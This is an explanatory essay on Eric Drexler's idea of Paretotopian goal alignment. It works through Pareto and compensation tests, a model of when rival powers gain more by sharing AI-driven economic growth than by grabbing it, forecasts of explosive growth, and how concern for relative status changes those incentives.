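# Paretotopian goal alignment: futures that almost everyone could prefer

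## What a Pareto improvement is and how it became a goal for the long term

A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and no party worse off, judged by each party's own preferences. It is named after the Italian economist Vilfredo Pareto (1848–1923), and economists mostly apply the idea to trades, taxes and reforms. The engineer Eric Drexler, known for his early writing on nanotechnology, applied it to the future of a world with advanced artificial intelligence. In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, a talk in London, Drexler (2018) proposed that people and states who agree on little else could still aim at futures that nearly all of them would strongly prefer to the present. He called such futures Paretotopian, a blend of "Pareto" and "utopia". He argued that a very large expansion of resources would make these futures the prudent aim even for selfish rivals.

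### Three people and their grain

Suppose Ada, Bram and Cleo live on grain, and each cares only about the size of their own store. The table shows their present holdings in sacks and four outcomes they could reach instead.

| | Ada | Bram | Cleo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 6 | 4 | 2 | 12 |
| Redistribution | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| Shared growth | 8 | 6 | 4 | 18 |
| Concentrated growth | 12 | 4 | 2 | 18 |
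| Largest total | 20 | 5 | 1 | 26 |

In a move from the present to Redistribution, Cleo gains the two sacks that Ada loses. As long as the total stays at 12, nobody can gain except at someone else's expense, and economists call such a situation zero-sum. Shared growth gives everyone two more sacks. A situation in which all parties can gain at once is positive-sum.

Shared growth is also a Pareto improvement on the present. So is Concentrated growth, in which Ada doubles her store while Bram and Cleo stay where they were, because the definition requires only that nobody lose. The Pareto criterion gives no reason to pick one over the other. Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, noted in a footnote that people can divide an increase in wealth in different ways, so they can reach several different end points without harming anyone. Here the increase is six sacks, and Ada, Bram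 and Cleo are again in a zero-sum contest over how to split it. Ada gets four more sacks under Concentrated growth than under Shared growth, while Bram and Cleo each get two fewer.

An outcome is Pareto-efficient when no available alternative would be a Pareto improvement on it. The present is not efficient. Redistribution, though equal, is not efficient either, because moving from it to Shared growth would give Ada four more sacks and Bram two more without making Cleo worse off. The other three outcomes are all efficient, but two of them are very unequal, since efficiency rules out waste and does not require fairness. Ada holds two thirds of the grain under Concentrated growth and more than three quarters under Largest total, where Cleo has only one of the 26 sacks. Hicks wrote that a society has indefinitely many possible optima, which differ in how they distribute its wealth.

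The outcome in the last row of the table, Largest total, is efficient and more than doubles the amount of grain, but it is not a Pareto improvement on the present because Cleo goes from two sacks to one. Moving to an efficient outcome with a larger total can still leave someone worse off.

Many economists of the 1930s had come to doubt that they could compare one person's satisfaction with another's, so they could not say whether Ada's 14 extra sacks outweigh Cleo's lost one. Hicks likened the problem to taking a temperature with an immense number of thermometers that all work on different principles. The Pareto standard is demanding, but it avoids this problem, since a change that harms nobody can be judged without such comparisons. However, it seldom applies, because most public policies hurt some group to benefit another. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative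 Economics and Economic Justice*, the Pareto principle generally cannot be used to judge such policies.

### The compensation test

Because the Pareto criterion can't rank changes that help some people and harm others, Hicks and his fellow economist Nicholas Kaldor proposed a weaker criterion in 1939. A change passes their compensation test if the winners could compensate the losers and still come out ahead, whether or not they do. Kaldor's example was Britain's repeal of the Corn Laws in 1846, which ended tariffs on imported grain, helping everyone who bought bread but harming landowners. He called whether the landowners should receive anything "a political question", as quoted in *Kaldor-Hicks compensation* in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law.

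The "Largest total" change passes the test because Ada could give Cleo one sack. The three would then have 19, 5 and 2 sacks, and nobody would have less than they do now. If Ada does give Cleo the sack, the change and the transfer together are a real Pareto improvement. If she keeps it, Cleo is poorer than before, but the change still passes the test. This is why the test is also called the potential Pareto improvement test.

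The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law points out that with a single good, such as grain, the test only compares totals. Any outcome with more than 12 sacks would pass, including one in which Cleo starves. The economist Tibor Scitovsky showed in 1941 that with several goods, a change may pass the test and then, once it has happened, reversing it may pass too.

Once Ada can give grain away, the split of 19, 5 and 2 becomes available. It is better than Concentrated growth for Ada and Bram and no worse for Cleo, so Concentrated growth is no longer efficient, although nothing about it has changed. Efficiency is always relative to the options people have, and Drexler's proposal depends on what happens when technology adds a great many options at once.

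### From economic reform to the future of the world

Drexler gave his talk at EA Global, a conference of the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out how to do the most good with limited means. He expected AI systems to automate more and more of research and development, including the development of AI itself, until productive capacity grew explosively. He also expected powerful decision-makers to see that growth coming at some point. He then discussed competition over resources, because people often regard it as the hard case. Rivals have opposed interests when resources are fixed or grow by a few per cent a year. But if resources grew a thousandfold, even a lopsided split could leave every party far better off than before. Drexler called the region of outcomes with very large gains for all "Paretotopia".

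He used deliberately extravagant examples. Strong AI, he said, could end poverty without changing the ranking of rich and poor. Billionaires would build starships, while the poorest people on Earth would have only orbital spacecraft. He added that he was serious. He also said the policies should be acceptable to the United States military, the Communist Party of China and billionaires, and should make the rural poor well-off.

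Much of the talk concerned the problem that nobody in government could seriously discuss such a future, because it lay outside the Overton window, the range of ideas that a community treats as reasonable at a given time. Drexler proposed preparing quietly. Researchers and unofficial diplomats could start with tamer versions of the same prospects, such as very cheap solar power instead of energy on the scale of the solar system, and draft agreements and contingency plans around them. Governments would then have an alternative ready when events discredited business as usual.

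On 13 August 2024, Drexler returned to the subject in his newsletter *AI Prospects*, then subtitled "Toward Global Goal Alignment", with an essay that had the same title as the talk. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* is narrower and more careful than the talk. It sets out the reasoning about resources step by step, defines its terms explicitly, and concedes that some things people want, above all power over others, do not become easier to share as wealth grows. *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler's later retrospective on the newsletter's first two years, places the idea in a larger strategic argument and adds that no state can be confident of winning a race for AI dominance. It also distinguishes motivation from security more clearly than the talk did: "Radical abundance addresses motivation; it doesn't address security." For security, Drexler looks to defensive weapons and ways for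 rivals to check on one another.

### How Drexler changes the definition

In the talk, Drexler described these futures as ones that would be "strongly approximately preferred by more or less everyone". All three qualifiers change the textbook definition of a Pareto improvement, and "approximately" and "more or less" loosen it.

"More or less everyone" relaxes the requirement that nobody lose. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* keeps the strict version in a footnote and defines Paretotopian outcomes as those in which (almost) everyone is better off and (almost) no one is worse off. Some allowance is unavoidable, because otherwise a single determined objector could disqualify any future. It is also a large allowance, since one percent of eight billion people is 80 million, and Drexler doesn't say how many losers "almost" permits.

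"Approximately" loosens the comparison itself. Drexler did not explain the word in the talk and dropped it from the essay, but it most likely means that a party may prefer the future on the whole while disliking parts of it or being unable to rank every detail. A remark at the end of the essay suggests the same reading. Drexler writes that deep disruption of human life seems inevitable to him in every scenario of great technological power, and that whether any realistic future, taken as a whole, is preferable to the present is moot in practice. On that view, the comparison is mostly about what people can influence, such as how many resources there are and how safely people can hold them.

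"Strongly," by contrast, makes the standard harder to meet. One additional sack for Ada and nothing for the others would be a Pareto improvement in the strict sense, but it would give Bram and Cleo no reason to help bring it about. A Paretotopian outcome must offer nearly every party a gain large enough to be worth working for and worth protecting from a quarrel over shares. Concentrated growth would therefore not qualify, but Shared growth might.

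Requiring people to strongly prefer a future also takes more information than the economists of 1939 wanted to use. The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law explains that the standard modern treatment represents a person's preferences as a ranking, which shows that she prefers one situation to another but not by how much. A ranking alone therefore can't show that a preference is strong. Judging strength still doesn't require comparing one person's gain with another's, because it is enough to know how much each person would give up or risk for her own gain.

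In the essay, the futures must also be accessible, because a world that pleases everyone is useless as a goal if people can't reach it. The baseline for comparison is the present as people alive today see it, though that choice is open to dispute.

### What "goal alignment" means here

In writing about AI, "alignment" usually means getting an AI system to do what its developers or users intend. Drexler uses "goal alignment" to mean the degree to which different people, organisations and states have reason to work for the same outcome. Those who have different values or dislike one another can still want the same future because of what each expects to get from it.

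Alignment in this sense comes in degrees, and it depends on the available options as much as on anyone's character. Ada and Cleo are opponents when their only options are the present and Redistribution. If Shared growth is also an option, both have reason to work for it, although neither has become kinder. *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* makes the same point about policy, that leaders can come to see their interests differently when they see different options. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide to Drexler's work, calls the approach "strategic judo". On this account, he hopes to arrange the situation so that governments pursue good outcomes out of their own interest rather than because he pushes them.

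### The argument in six premises

Drexler nowhere sets out his case as a numbered list, but the talk, the essay and the retrospective together support this reconstruction.

1. Resources can grow enormously. AI that automates research and production could multiply the total by something like a thousand, and do so within the period for which today's decision-makers plan. World economic growth has typically run at about 3.5 per cent a year, a rate at which a thousandfold increase takes two centuries.

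2. More resources matter less and less to their holder. Seen from today's position, the step from current wealth to a fair share of the new total is huge, and the further step from a fair share to nearly everything is small.

3. Grabbing risks conflict. A party that tries to take most of the gains will provoke resistance from the others, and in the worst case a war that destroys what they were fighting over. A party that aims for a division the others can accept is more likely to win support.

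4. A reasonable division is available. Many different ways of sharing the gains would leave every party far better off, so the parties do not have to agree on one exact idea of fairness before they can cooperate.

5. Security can be had without dominance. A state might accept that grabbing is pointless and still arm itself for fear of a richer neighbour. Drexler's reply is that AI-driven production could supply defences good enough to make attack unprofitable even for a party with far more resources, a condition he calls defensive stability.

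6. Actors can see all this in time. The prospect of abundance can change what governments do only if they understand it beforehand, while they are still choosing between an arms race and an agreement.

If all six premises hold, each actor best serves its own interests by working for an outcome that the others will also find acceptable. In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler describes his method as conditional analysis. He assumes a good outcome and reasons backwards to what it would require, rather than forecasting that it will happen. Several of the premises are therefore tasks as well as assumptions. Somebody has to build the defences, and somebody has to explain the prospect to governments before they commit to a race.

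## Why a much larger total makes grabbing less attractive

Drexler's case that abundance would weaken rivalry rests on a model in which two parties, A and B, together hold everything. Each starts with 0.5 of a total of 1. The total then grows by a factor of k, and A can either accept half, which leaves each party with k/2, or try to take 90 per cent and leave B with the rest.

In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler compares these outcomes in diagrams without assigning them probabilities. If we also assume that a failed attempt puts A back at 0.5, because the quarrel has used up all the growth, we can calculate a break-even risk. This is the chance of failure at which trying for 90 per cent is worth as much to A as accepting half. Selfish calculation favours the attempt only if A thinks failure is less likely than that.

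### Half, or a try for 90 per cent

Let F be the utility A gains by moving from 0.5 to a fair share, and G the utility it gains by moving from 0.5 to 90 per cent of the new total. An attempt that fails with probability p has an expected gain of (1 − p) × G, since failure brings no gain at all. Setting this equal to F and solving for p gives

break-even risk = 1 − F/G.

The result depends on how utility rises with resources. Drexler uses logarithmic utility, so each doubling of resources adds the same amount of welfare. The gain from any increase is the natural logarithm (ln) of the ratio of new to old holdings. For A, F is therefore ln(k), and G is ln(1.8k) because 0.9k is 1.8k times the original 0.5.

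If the total grows by half, so that k is 1.5, A can have 0.75 by settling or 1.35 by grabbing. The gains in utility are 0.41 and 0.99. Settling gives A 41 per cent of the utility gain from a successful grab, so A should attempt the grab unless the chance of failure is above 59 per cent. If the total grows a thousandfold, A can have 500 by settling or 900 by grabbing, and the utility gains are 6.91 and 7.50. Settling then gives A 92 per cent of the gain from a successful grab, so A should settle if the chance of failure is above about 8 per cent.

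The outcome for B changes even more. When k is 1.5, a B left with 10 per cent has 0.15, less than a third of what it started with. When k is 1,000, it has 100, which is 200 times its old holdings. B breaks even at fivefold growth, where a tenth of the new total equals half of the old one. Drexler made a related observation in the 2018 talk, that with enough growth, taking all of the gains becomes a larger demand than taking 90 per cent of the total. At k = 1.5, A could keep all of the growth and hold only two thirds of the total, so to reach 90 per cent it must also take some of what B already owns. At k = 1,000, keeping all of the growth would give A 99.95 per cent of the total.

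### The prize stays the same and the stake grows

Under logarithmic utility, the difference in value between half and 90 per cent of the total stays the same as the total grows. The extra value of 90 per cent is ln 1.8k − ln k, which is ln 1.8, or about 0.59, so A gains as much by beating B when the total has grown by half as when it has grown a thousandfold.

A can be sure of ln k by settling, and grabbing puts that amount at risk. It rises from 0.41 to 6.91, as if A were offered the same prize twice, first for staking a week's wages and then for staking seventeen weeks' wages. The break-even risk falls only because the stake has grown.

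Drexler's wording on this point is inconsistent. In the main text of *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, he correctly says that the difference between the two shares shrinks relative to the shared interest in getting the expansion at all. But in a footnote he adds that, under logarithmic utility, the marginal utility of capturing a greater share diminishes, which is false if taken literally. He acknowledges the difficulty in an earlier footnote, in his 2024 essay. There he imagines someone with $100,000 a year to spend who might stay there or rise to $200,000, and then the same person due to receive either $100 million or $200 million. A logarithmic function assigns the same value to both doublings, but he observes that most people would care far more about the first. He infers that the value of an outcome depends on the position from which a person views it, and that a fixed utility function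 misses this.

The argument doesn't need the inference, since the growing stake already lowers the break-even risk. A simpler explanation for the observation about the two doublings is that utility flattens faster than a logarithm. If the utility of holdings x is −1/x, for example, the first doubling is worth a thousand times as much as the second, whatever the person's standpoint. The two explanations have different implications once the person is rich. Someone with a fixed and very flat curve will still consider the second doubling trivial, at least compared with a risk of being killed. If standpoint is what matters, then once the same person has $100 million, doubling it to $200 million will seem attractive.

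### How quickly does more become worth less?

Economists measure this flattening with the index of relative risk aversion. An index of 0 means utility is linear, so an extra sack of grain is worth the same to a rich farmer as to a poor one. At an index of 1, where utility is logarithmic, doubling someone's holdings halves the value of an extra sack. At 2, where the utility of holdings x is −1/x, doubling the holdings cuts that value to a quarter. The table gives the break-even risk for each of these indexes and for 1.4.

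| Growth factor k | Linear (0) | Logarithmic (1) | Index 1.4 | −1/x (2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 71% | 59% | 54% | 47% |
| 2 | 62% | 46% | 40% | 31% |
| 10 | 47% | 20% | 12% | 5% |
| 100 | 45% | 11% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 8% | 1.4% | 0.04% |

With linear utility, growth beyond a factor of ten barely changes the break-even risk. However large the total, half of it is only five ninths as much as 90 per cent of it, so the break-even risk never falls below 44 per cent. Actors who want as much of something as possible, as some moral views recommend, would therefore remain willing to gamble. At the other end of the table, a party with utility −1/x should refuse a grab that has one chance in 2,000 of failing.

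The intermediate column comes from policy practice. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that people usually have an index above 1, and that US federal guidelines for cost-benefit analysis assumed 1.4. Someone with logarithmic utility is indifferent to a fair coin toss that doubles or halves her wealth. Someone with an index of 1.4 refuses that toss and needs a 57 per cent chance of doubling to accept. If 1.4 is about right, Drexler's use of logarithmic utility understates his case, because the break-even risk at k = 1,000 falls from 8 per cent to 1.4 per cent.

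The guideline figure is a convention for comparing costs and benefits among people with ordinary incomes, so applying it to incomes a thousand times larger is a long extrapolation. Drexler gives two reasons to expect the curve to flatten further at such incomes. People can satisfy some desires completely, and more of what they want may consist of information, which one person can use without depriving another. But the index describes what individuals want for their own consumption, while governments and companies make most of the choices in Drexler's argument. A leader who wants resources to outrank or overpower a rival may care about the last 40 per cent very much, however large the total.

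### What a failed grab costs, and whether B would fight

The assumption that a failed grab leaves A with its present 0.5 is generous, since wars usually leave people worse off. If failure instead leaves A with half of its present holdings, the logarithmic break-even risk falls from 59 to 35 per cent at k = 1.5, but only from 7.8 to 7.2 per cent at k = 1,000. If failure leaves A with a hundredth of its present holdings, the break-even risks are about 10 and 5 per cent respectively.

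When the alternative to agreement is a ruinous war, as it has been between nuclear powers, fear of that war provides most of the deterrent even without growth. The prospect of abundance makes the most difference in contests that a party could lose without much harm, such as a campaign of sabotage or a scramble for unclaimed resources.

The break-even risk is also only the highest risk at which a grab would be worthwhile for A. The actual risk depends on B, and a larger total weakens the case for Drexler's expectation that a grab would provoke resistance. At k = 1.5, resistance is plausible because B is about to lose most of what it has and would be better off even if a fight merely restored the old division. At k = 1,000, B is about to become 200 times richer. If it resists, it may win its full half, or it may end up back at 0.5. With logarithmic utility, it should resist only if its own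 chance of failure is below 23 per cent. Because further gains add less utility as wealth grows, B is more willing to accept a tenth, just as A is more willing to accept half.

If A can complete the grab before B can respond, it might therefore estimate its chance of failure at well under 8 per cent. The grab then remains a bad bet only if B is willing to fight for some reason besides its material losses, such as anger or fear of what A will do with nine times B's resources.

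MacAskill and Moorhouse give a version of the argument that avoids part of this problem. They expect the United States and China, by default, to compete for a larger share of the world's resources, perhaps by sabotaging each other. If cooperation makes the total much larger or much more likely to materialise, a smaller share of it can amount to more than either side could expect to win by competing. This holds even with linear utility, so the argument doesn't depend on satiation. If A would get half of 1,000 by cooperating, winning 90 per cent in a contest would match that only if the total afterwards were at least 556. A should therefore cooperate if the contest would destroy or prevent more than about 44 per cent of the growth. The argument does require the growth to depend heavily on cooperation, so it would not persuade a country that could achieve most of the growth alone.

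### One decision or ten

According to Drexler's essay, all of this applies only if decision-makers face "in effect a single-step decision" about the whole expansion. He doesn't work out how different a series of small decisions would be, but this is easy to do with the model.

A thousandfold expansion is almost exactly ten doublings. Suppose that A and B hold equal shares before each doubling, and that each time A can either accept half of the next total or try for 90 per cent. If the attempt fails, A loses only its gain from that doubling. Each decision is then the same as a single decision with k = 2, so the break-even risk is 46 per cent. Because logarithmic utility depends only on ratios, the break-even risk is still 46 per cent at the tenth doubling, when A is already 512 times richer than when it started. A flatter curve lowers it but still keeps it the same at every doubling, at 40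 per cent with an index of 1.4 and 31 per cent with −1/x.

Suppose A thinks a grab has a 20 per cent chance of failing. If it makes one decision about the whole expansion, it settles for half, because 20 per cent is well above the 8 per cent threshold at which settling becomes the better choice. With the same preferences, growth and odds, it grabs at the first opportunity if it decides separately at each doubling, because the threshold is then 46 per cent.

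Whether the condition holds therefore depends on what A believes it would lose if a grab failed. In the talk, Drexler spoke of a decision horizon that spans the whole change, and a far-sighted A could have one even if growth came in steps. If A expects to lose all ten doublings by failing at the first, and to secure 90 per cent for good by succeeding, its break-even risk is again 8 per cent. But that figure rises as the expansion proceeds, because A has less left to lose. It is about 15 per cent with five doublings to come and about 30 per cent with two. At the last doubling it is back to 46 per cent, even for the most far-sighted party.

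Governments rarely plan across ten doublings. Ministers serve for a few years, and their successors can reopen whatever they settled. An early agreement on how to divide all later growth would replace the ten decisions with one, if both sides expected it to hold. Without such an agreement, or at least a widely shared view of how much growth is still to come, nobody makes the choice that the 8 per cent figure describes.

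### How fast the total would have to grow

At the usual growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year, output would take two centuries to grow a thousandfold, far longer than anyone plans for. To grow that much within 20 years, it would have to increase by about 41 per cent a year, doubling every two years. The next table shows the effect of several growth rates, assuming that each lasted for 20 years and A made a single decision about the whole period.

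| Growth per year | Growth factor k after 20 years | Break-even risk, logarithmic utility |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 1.6 | 54% |
| 3.5% | 2 | 46% |
| 10% | 7 | 24% |
| 30% | 190 | 10% |
| 41% | 1,000 | 8% |

The first increases in growth account for most of the fall in break-even risk. Raising growth from 3.5 to 10 per cent a year nearly halves the risk, although it leaves the world far short of a thousandfold expansion. Drexler's argument doesn't fail if his factor is too high, but it needs growth well outside historical experience.

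Better technology alone would probably not make the total large enough. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that technological progress added about 1 per cent a year to average incomes over the last century, which multiplies them by 2.7. They think AI could well compress a century of such progress into a decade, but if the total grows by that factor (k = 2.7), the break-even risk is still 37 per cent. A larger factor requires many more machines as well as better ones.

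Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast that stock could grow. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from every other. He calculates that physical output could double roughly every year if AI could do all the work people do, including physical work through robots, and industries put their output into building more capacity. Today Americans consume about four fifths of what they produce, and more factories would be of little use because nobody could staff them. An automated economy can build its own workers, so it can reinvest far more.

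At that rate, ten doublings take a decade. If the economy reinvested only half of its output, each doubling would take 20 months and all ten about 17 years. If it gave up fossil fuels, each doubling would take closer to two years than one, which is about the pace needed for a thousandfold expansion in 20 years. Binder assumes no new technology. He thinks overall production would take several years to double for the first time, because today's economy has few robots and few of the machine tools that make them.

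Binder's figures measure physical output rather than GDP, since the prices of machine-made goods would collapse. That fits reasonably well with Drexler's use of "resources". However, an economy growing at the maximum rate produces mostly machinery, materials and energy, which people don't consume directly. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's output. If people wanted little more than that, the relevant increase would be closer to tenfold than a thousandfold.

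A thousandfold expansion would also strain the planet. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, humanity uses energy equal to about 0.01 per cent of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so a thousand times as much would equal about a tenth of it. Industry would have to become far more efficient or move partly into space.

Binder's calculation also poses a problem for a model that begins with equal shares. He notes that if production doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. If A had that head start and were otherwise equal to B, A would hold 80 per cent of the total without taking anything from anyone.

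### The case against explosive growth

The main objection is that an economy needs many things at once. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, model production as a set of tasks that substitute poorly for one another, so the scarcest tasks, which they call "weak links", limit total output. Total output therefore stays finite even if output of some tasks is unlimited. If machines became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP, GDP would rise by only 18 per cent under their preferred value for substitutability between tasks. The same formula implies that infinite productivity at 95 per cent of all tasks would multiply GDP by about 3.6.

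They also simulate growth over time, in a draft whose numbers they mark as preliminary. If AI continues the historical pattern of automation, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. In a more extreme case, machines across the whole economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then approaches 10 per cent a year by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need human labour. The infinite income isn't a literal forecast, but it means that a thousandfold expansion is possible even in the sceptics' model. That expansion would come later than enthusiasts expect, and only once machines can do every essential task.

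Binder replies that people freed from other work can do the leftover tasks. If humans must still handle one task in 20, output can grow 20-fold before workers run short. Jones and Tonetti's formula gives 3.6-fold instead, largely because it holds the output of the remaining tasks fixed. That assumption can't explain the slow growth in their simulations, where labour does move to the tasks that still need it. The simulated growth depends on how long people remain essential, which Jones and Tonetti infer from how quickly machines improved in the past. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written in reply, also attributes the disagreement to this timing. Its author expects automation to come earlier and therefore predicts growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040.

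Automation might come earlier because AI can speed up its own development. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says an explosion depends on whether the research labour added by AI systems outweighs the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Progress accelerates if a ratio r is above 1, and the paper cites estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, with substantial uncertainty. It estimates that productivity gains are not yet large enough to set off an explosion but are probably approaching that level. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) adds feedback between AI and the rest of the economy, in which higher output funds more research. In a simple simulation, full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation elsewhere lead to a singularity, or unbounded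 growth, within six years.

Better software doesn't by itself produce steel or houses, though. Trammell and Korinek, reviewing the theory, conclude that fully automating production would be enough to raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not be enough to cause it. By that standard, robots matter more than research, and the evidence on their production is mixed. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, with output doubling every six months from a tiny base. They also made 570,000 robotic arms, but that output doubles only every eight years.

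Most economists expect far less than a thousandfold expansion. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, forecasters with a record of accuracy and the general public. The median member of every group expected the US economy to grow by 2.5 per cent a year. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the economists gave a 14 per cent probability to a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. Even in that scenario, they expected annual growth of only 3.5 per cent by 2050. The AI experts expected 5.3 per cent, Morningstar reported.

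Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Further progress in AI may therefore do little to change the economists' minds until it affects economic output. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, are more open to the possibility of explosive growth. They considered nine counterarguments, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and found most of them unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence was unwarranted, and put the odds of explosive growth by 2100 at about even if AI can broadly replace human labour.

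The choice between settling and grabbing depends on the growth that A expects. A government that believes its economists' forecast that the total will double in 20 years has a break-even risk of 46 per cent, even if the thousandfold expansion is actually coming. But the government doesn't have to be convinced of the expansion for this risk to fall. With logarithmic utility, the risk drops to 31 per cent if it gives the thousandfold expansion one chance in ten and otherwise expects a doubling, and to 13 per cent if it thinks the two equally likely.

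## Status, scarce goods and power over others

The break-even risks above assume that A and B each care only about their own holdings. People often care about the other party's holdings too. Suppose Ada is about to become enormously rich and Cleo comfortable. Cleo may dislike being so far below Ada. She may expect Ada to outbid her for the village's only plot with a view of the lake. Or she may fear that Ada will use her wealth to run the village.

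Giving everyone more grain affects each of these worries differently. It can't raise both women's rank, because Cleo can only move up if Ada moves down. It raises the price of the plot, because people have more grain to offer for the same land. Its effect on Cleo's fear depends on how easily Ada can use grain to gain power over people, and on whether Cleo's own grain makes her harder to coerce.

### Adding status to the model

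Let w be the weight that a party gives to its standing relative to the other party, and 1 − w the weight it gives to its own growth:

welfare = (1 − w) × ln(own growth) + w × ln(own holdings ÷ the other's holdings)

"Own growth" means new holdings divided by old. Both terms are zero today, when each party holds 0.5, so a positive result means a party is better off than it is now. At w = 0, this is the earlier model. At w = 1, only the ratio counts, so no amount of growth can help both parties.

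Suppose the total grows a thousandfold and B receives 10 per cent. B's holdings grow 200-fold, which adds 5.30 (ln 200), but A now has nine times as much as B, which subtracts 2.20 (ln 9). B's welfare is therefore 5.30 − 7.50w, which is negative if w exceeds about 0.71. If B cares this much about rank, it would prefer that the expansion had not happened, even though it is 200 times richer.

Caring about status also makes A more willing to attempt a grab. At w = 0.5, A's welfare is 3.45 if it settles for half of the new total and 4.85 if it grabs successfully. The break-even risk of failure is 29 per cent, up from 8 per cent when A cares only about its own holdings. B also becomes more willing to fight, and should resist the grab if its own chance of failure is below 55 per cent, up from 23 per cent.

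| Weight on relative standing (w) | A's break-even risk | B should resist if its chance of failure is below | Growth needed before a tenth of the total leaves B better off than today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8% | 23% | 5-fold |
| 0.16 | 13% | 29% | 8-fold |
| 0.33 | 20% | 39% | 15-fold |
| 0.5 | 29% | 55% | 45-fold |
| 0.75 | 51% | Any chance | 3,600-fold |

The middle two columns assume thousandfold growth, and that a failed grab or a failed defence returns both parties to their present holdings.

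In *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler replies to the problem of status that very unequal wealth ratios can persist while everyone lives well. The formula supports him. If both parties' holdings grow by a factor of k, the ratio between them stays the same and each gains (1 − w) × ln k, which is positive for anyone who cares at all about their own holdings. Both can also gain when the ratio changes. At w = 0.5 and thousandfold growth, both gain from any division that gives each of them at least 2.2 per cent of the total.

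But the reply depends on keeping everyone's relative position the same. It offers little to people at the bottom who want to rise, or to a country that expects to overtake its rival within twenty years and would see a permanent ratio between them as a defeat.

### How much do people care about relative income?

Most of the evidence comes from surveys about imaginary worlds, a method Sara Solnick and David Hemenway popularised in 1998. In one question, people chose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. A third of respondents chose the lower income with the higher rank. In the formula, that choice implies a w above 0.33, because these respondents would give up half their income to earn twice as much as others instead of half as much.

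Earlier surveys of this kind mostly used students or other groups that were easy to recruit. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany. Respondents chose between having €3,000 a month while others had €2,000, and having €4,000 while others had €6,000, with the same prices in both cases. The first option was chosen by 32.8 per cent, which implies that about a third of Germans have a w above 0.26. Fewer respondents made the equivalent choice for leisure (25.3 per cent) or debt (16.4 per cent). Their children's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the relative advantage than the absolute one. People who said that they often compare themselves with others were more likely to choose the relative advantage for every item except debt, which suggests that the answers do reflect a concern with relative standing.

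Other surveys estimate the weight itself. Alpizar, Carlsson and Johansson-Stenman (2005), in *How Much do We Care About Absolute Versus Relative Income and Consumption?*, attributed about 45 per cent of the benefit of a higher income to the rise in relative income. In the model, a w of 0.45 gives a break-even risk of 26 per cent. They also found that absolute quality mattered for every good, even cars and housing, and that relative standing mattered even for holidays and insurance.

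A more recent estimate, from *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?* (Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2025), is much lower. In its experiments, 4,934 Americans chose between societies that differed in the participant's own income, the average income and what others believed the participant earned. On average, participants would give up 0.164 per cent of their income to lower the average by 1 per cent. With logarithms, that figure is w, and it puts the break-even risk at only 13 per cent. Participants would give up more, 0.259 per cent of their income, for others to believe that they earned 1 per cent more. People may want to look rich because others may treat them better, as well as out of vanity.

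Participants disagreed widely. Some would have paid to make other people richer, perhaps because rich neighbours support better public services. In the version about school grades, people on average wanted their peers to do better. Bottan and colleagues' preferred estimates also come from an indirect question. To discourage polite answers, they paid participants a bonus for correctly predicting what most others would choose, on the assumption that people project their own wishes onto others. When asked directly, participants claimed on average to want to look poorer.

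Some critics doubt that such surveys reveal much. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on how researchers construct the questions, and that in practice people choose higher real incomes. *People barely care about relative income*, an online discussion, considers the argument that if rank among neighbours mattered greatly, more people would presumably move somewhere poor. One participant replied that people may compare themselves with friends and colleagues, who stay the same after a move. Earlier work that Bottan and colleagues cite did find that people are more likely to move to places with lower average incomes. It seems that most people care somewhat about relative income and only a minority would sacrifice a great deal for it.

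### Does growth make status matter more?

None of these surveys asked people to imagine being 200 times richer, and some results suggest that people care more about rank as they get richer. When Solnick and Hemenway multiplied all the incomes in their question by four, the share choosing rank rose from 33 to 48 per cent, although the ratios between the incomes were unchanged. Behringer and colleagues found some evidence that people dissatisfied with their income were less inclined to choose rank, probably because they needed the money. They concluded that their survey likely understates how much people care about relative income.

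This is a problem for one of Drexler's supporting arguments. He expects conflict to fall as people's wants are satiated, and in the model without status it does. But if the desire for rank does not satiate, rank may be all that is left to fight over once people have nearly everything they want for themselves. We can test this by replacing the logarithmic utility curve with the −1/x curve, under which material wants satiate faster, and scaling the two so that a small material gain is worth the same today under both. A w of only 0.16 then gives a break-even risk of 30 per cent, compared with 13 per cent under logarithmic utility. At w = 0.5 the risk is 69 per cent, and B is worse off with a tenth of the total if its w exceeds 0.31, compared with 0.71 under logarithmic utility.

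I put little weight on the exact figures because they depend on the assumption that doubling one's lead always adds the same amount of welfare.

A leader might care only about being ahead, not about the size of the lead. A narrow majority of the resources would then be enough.

### Giving up gains to stay ahead of a rival group

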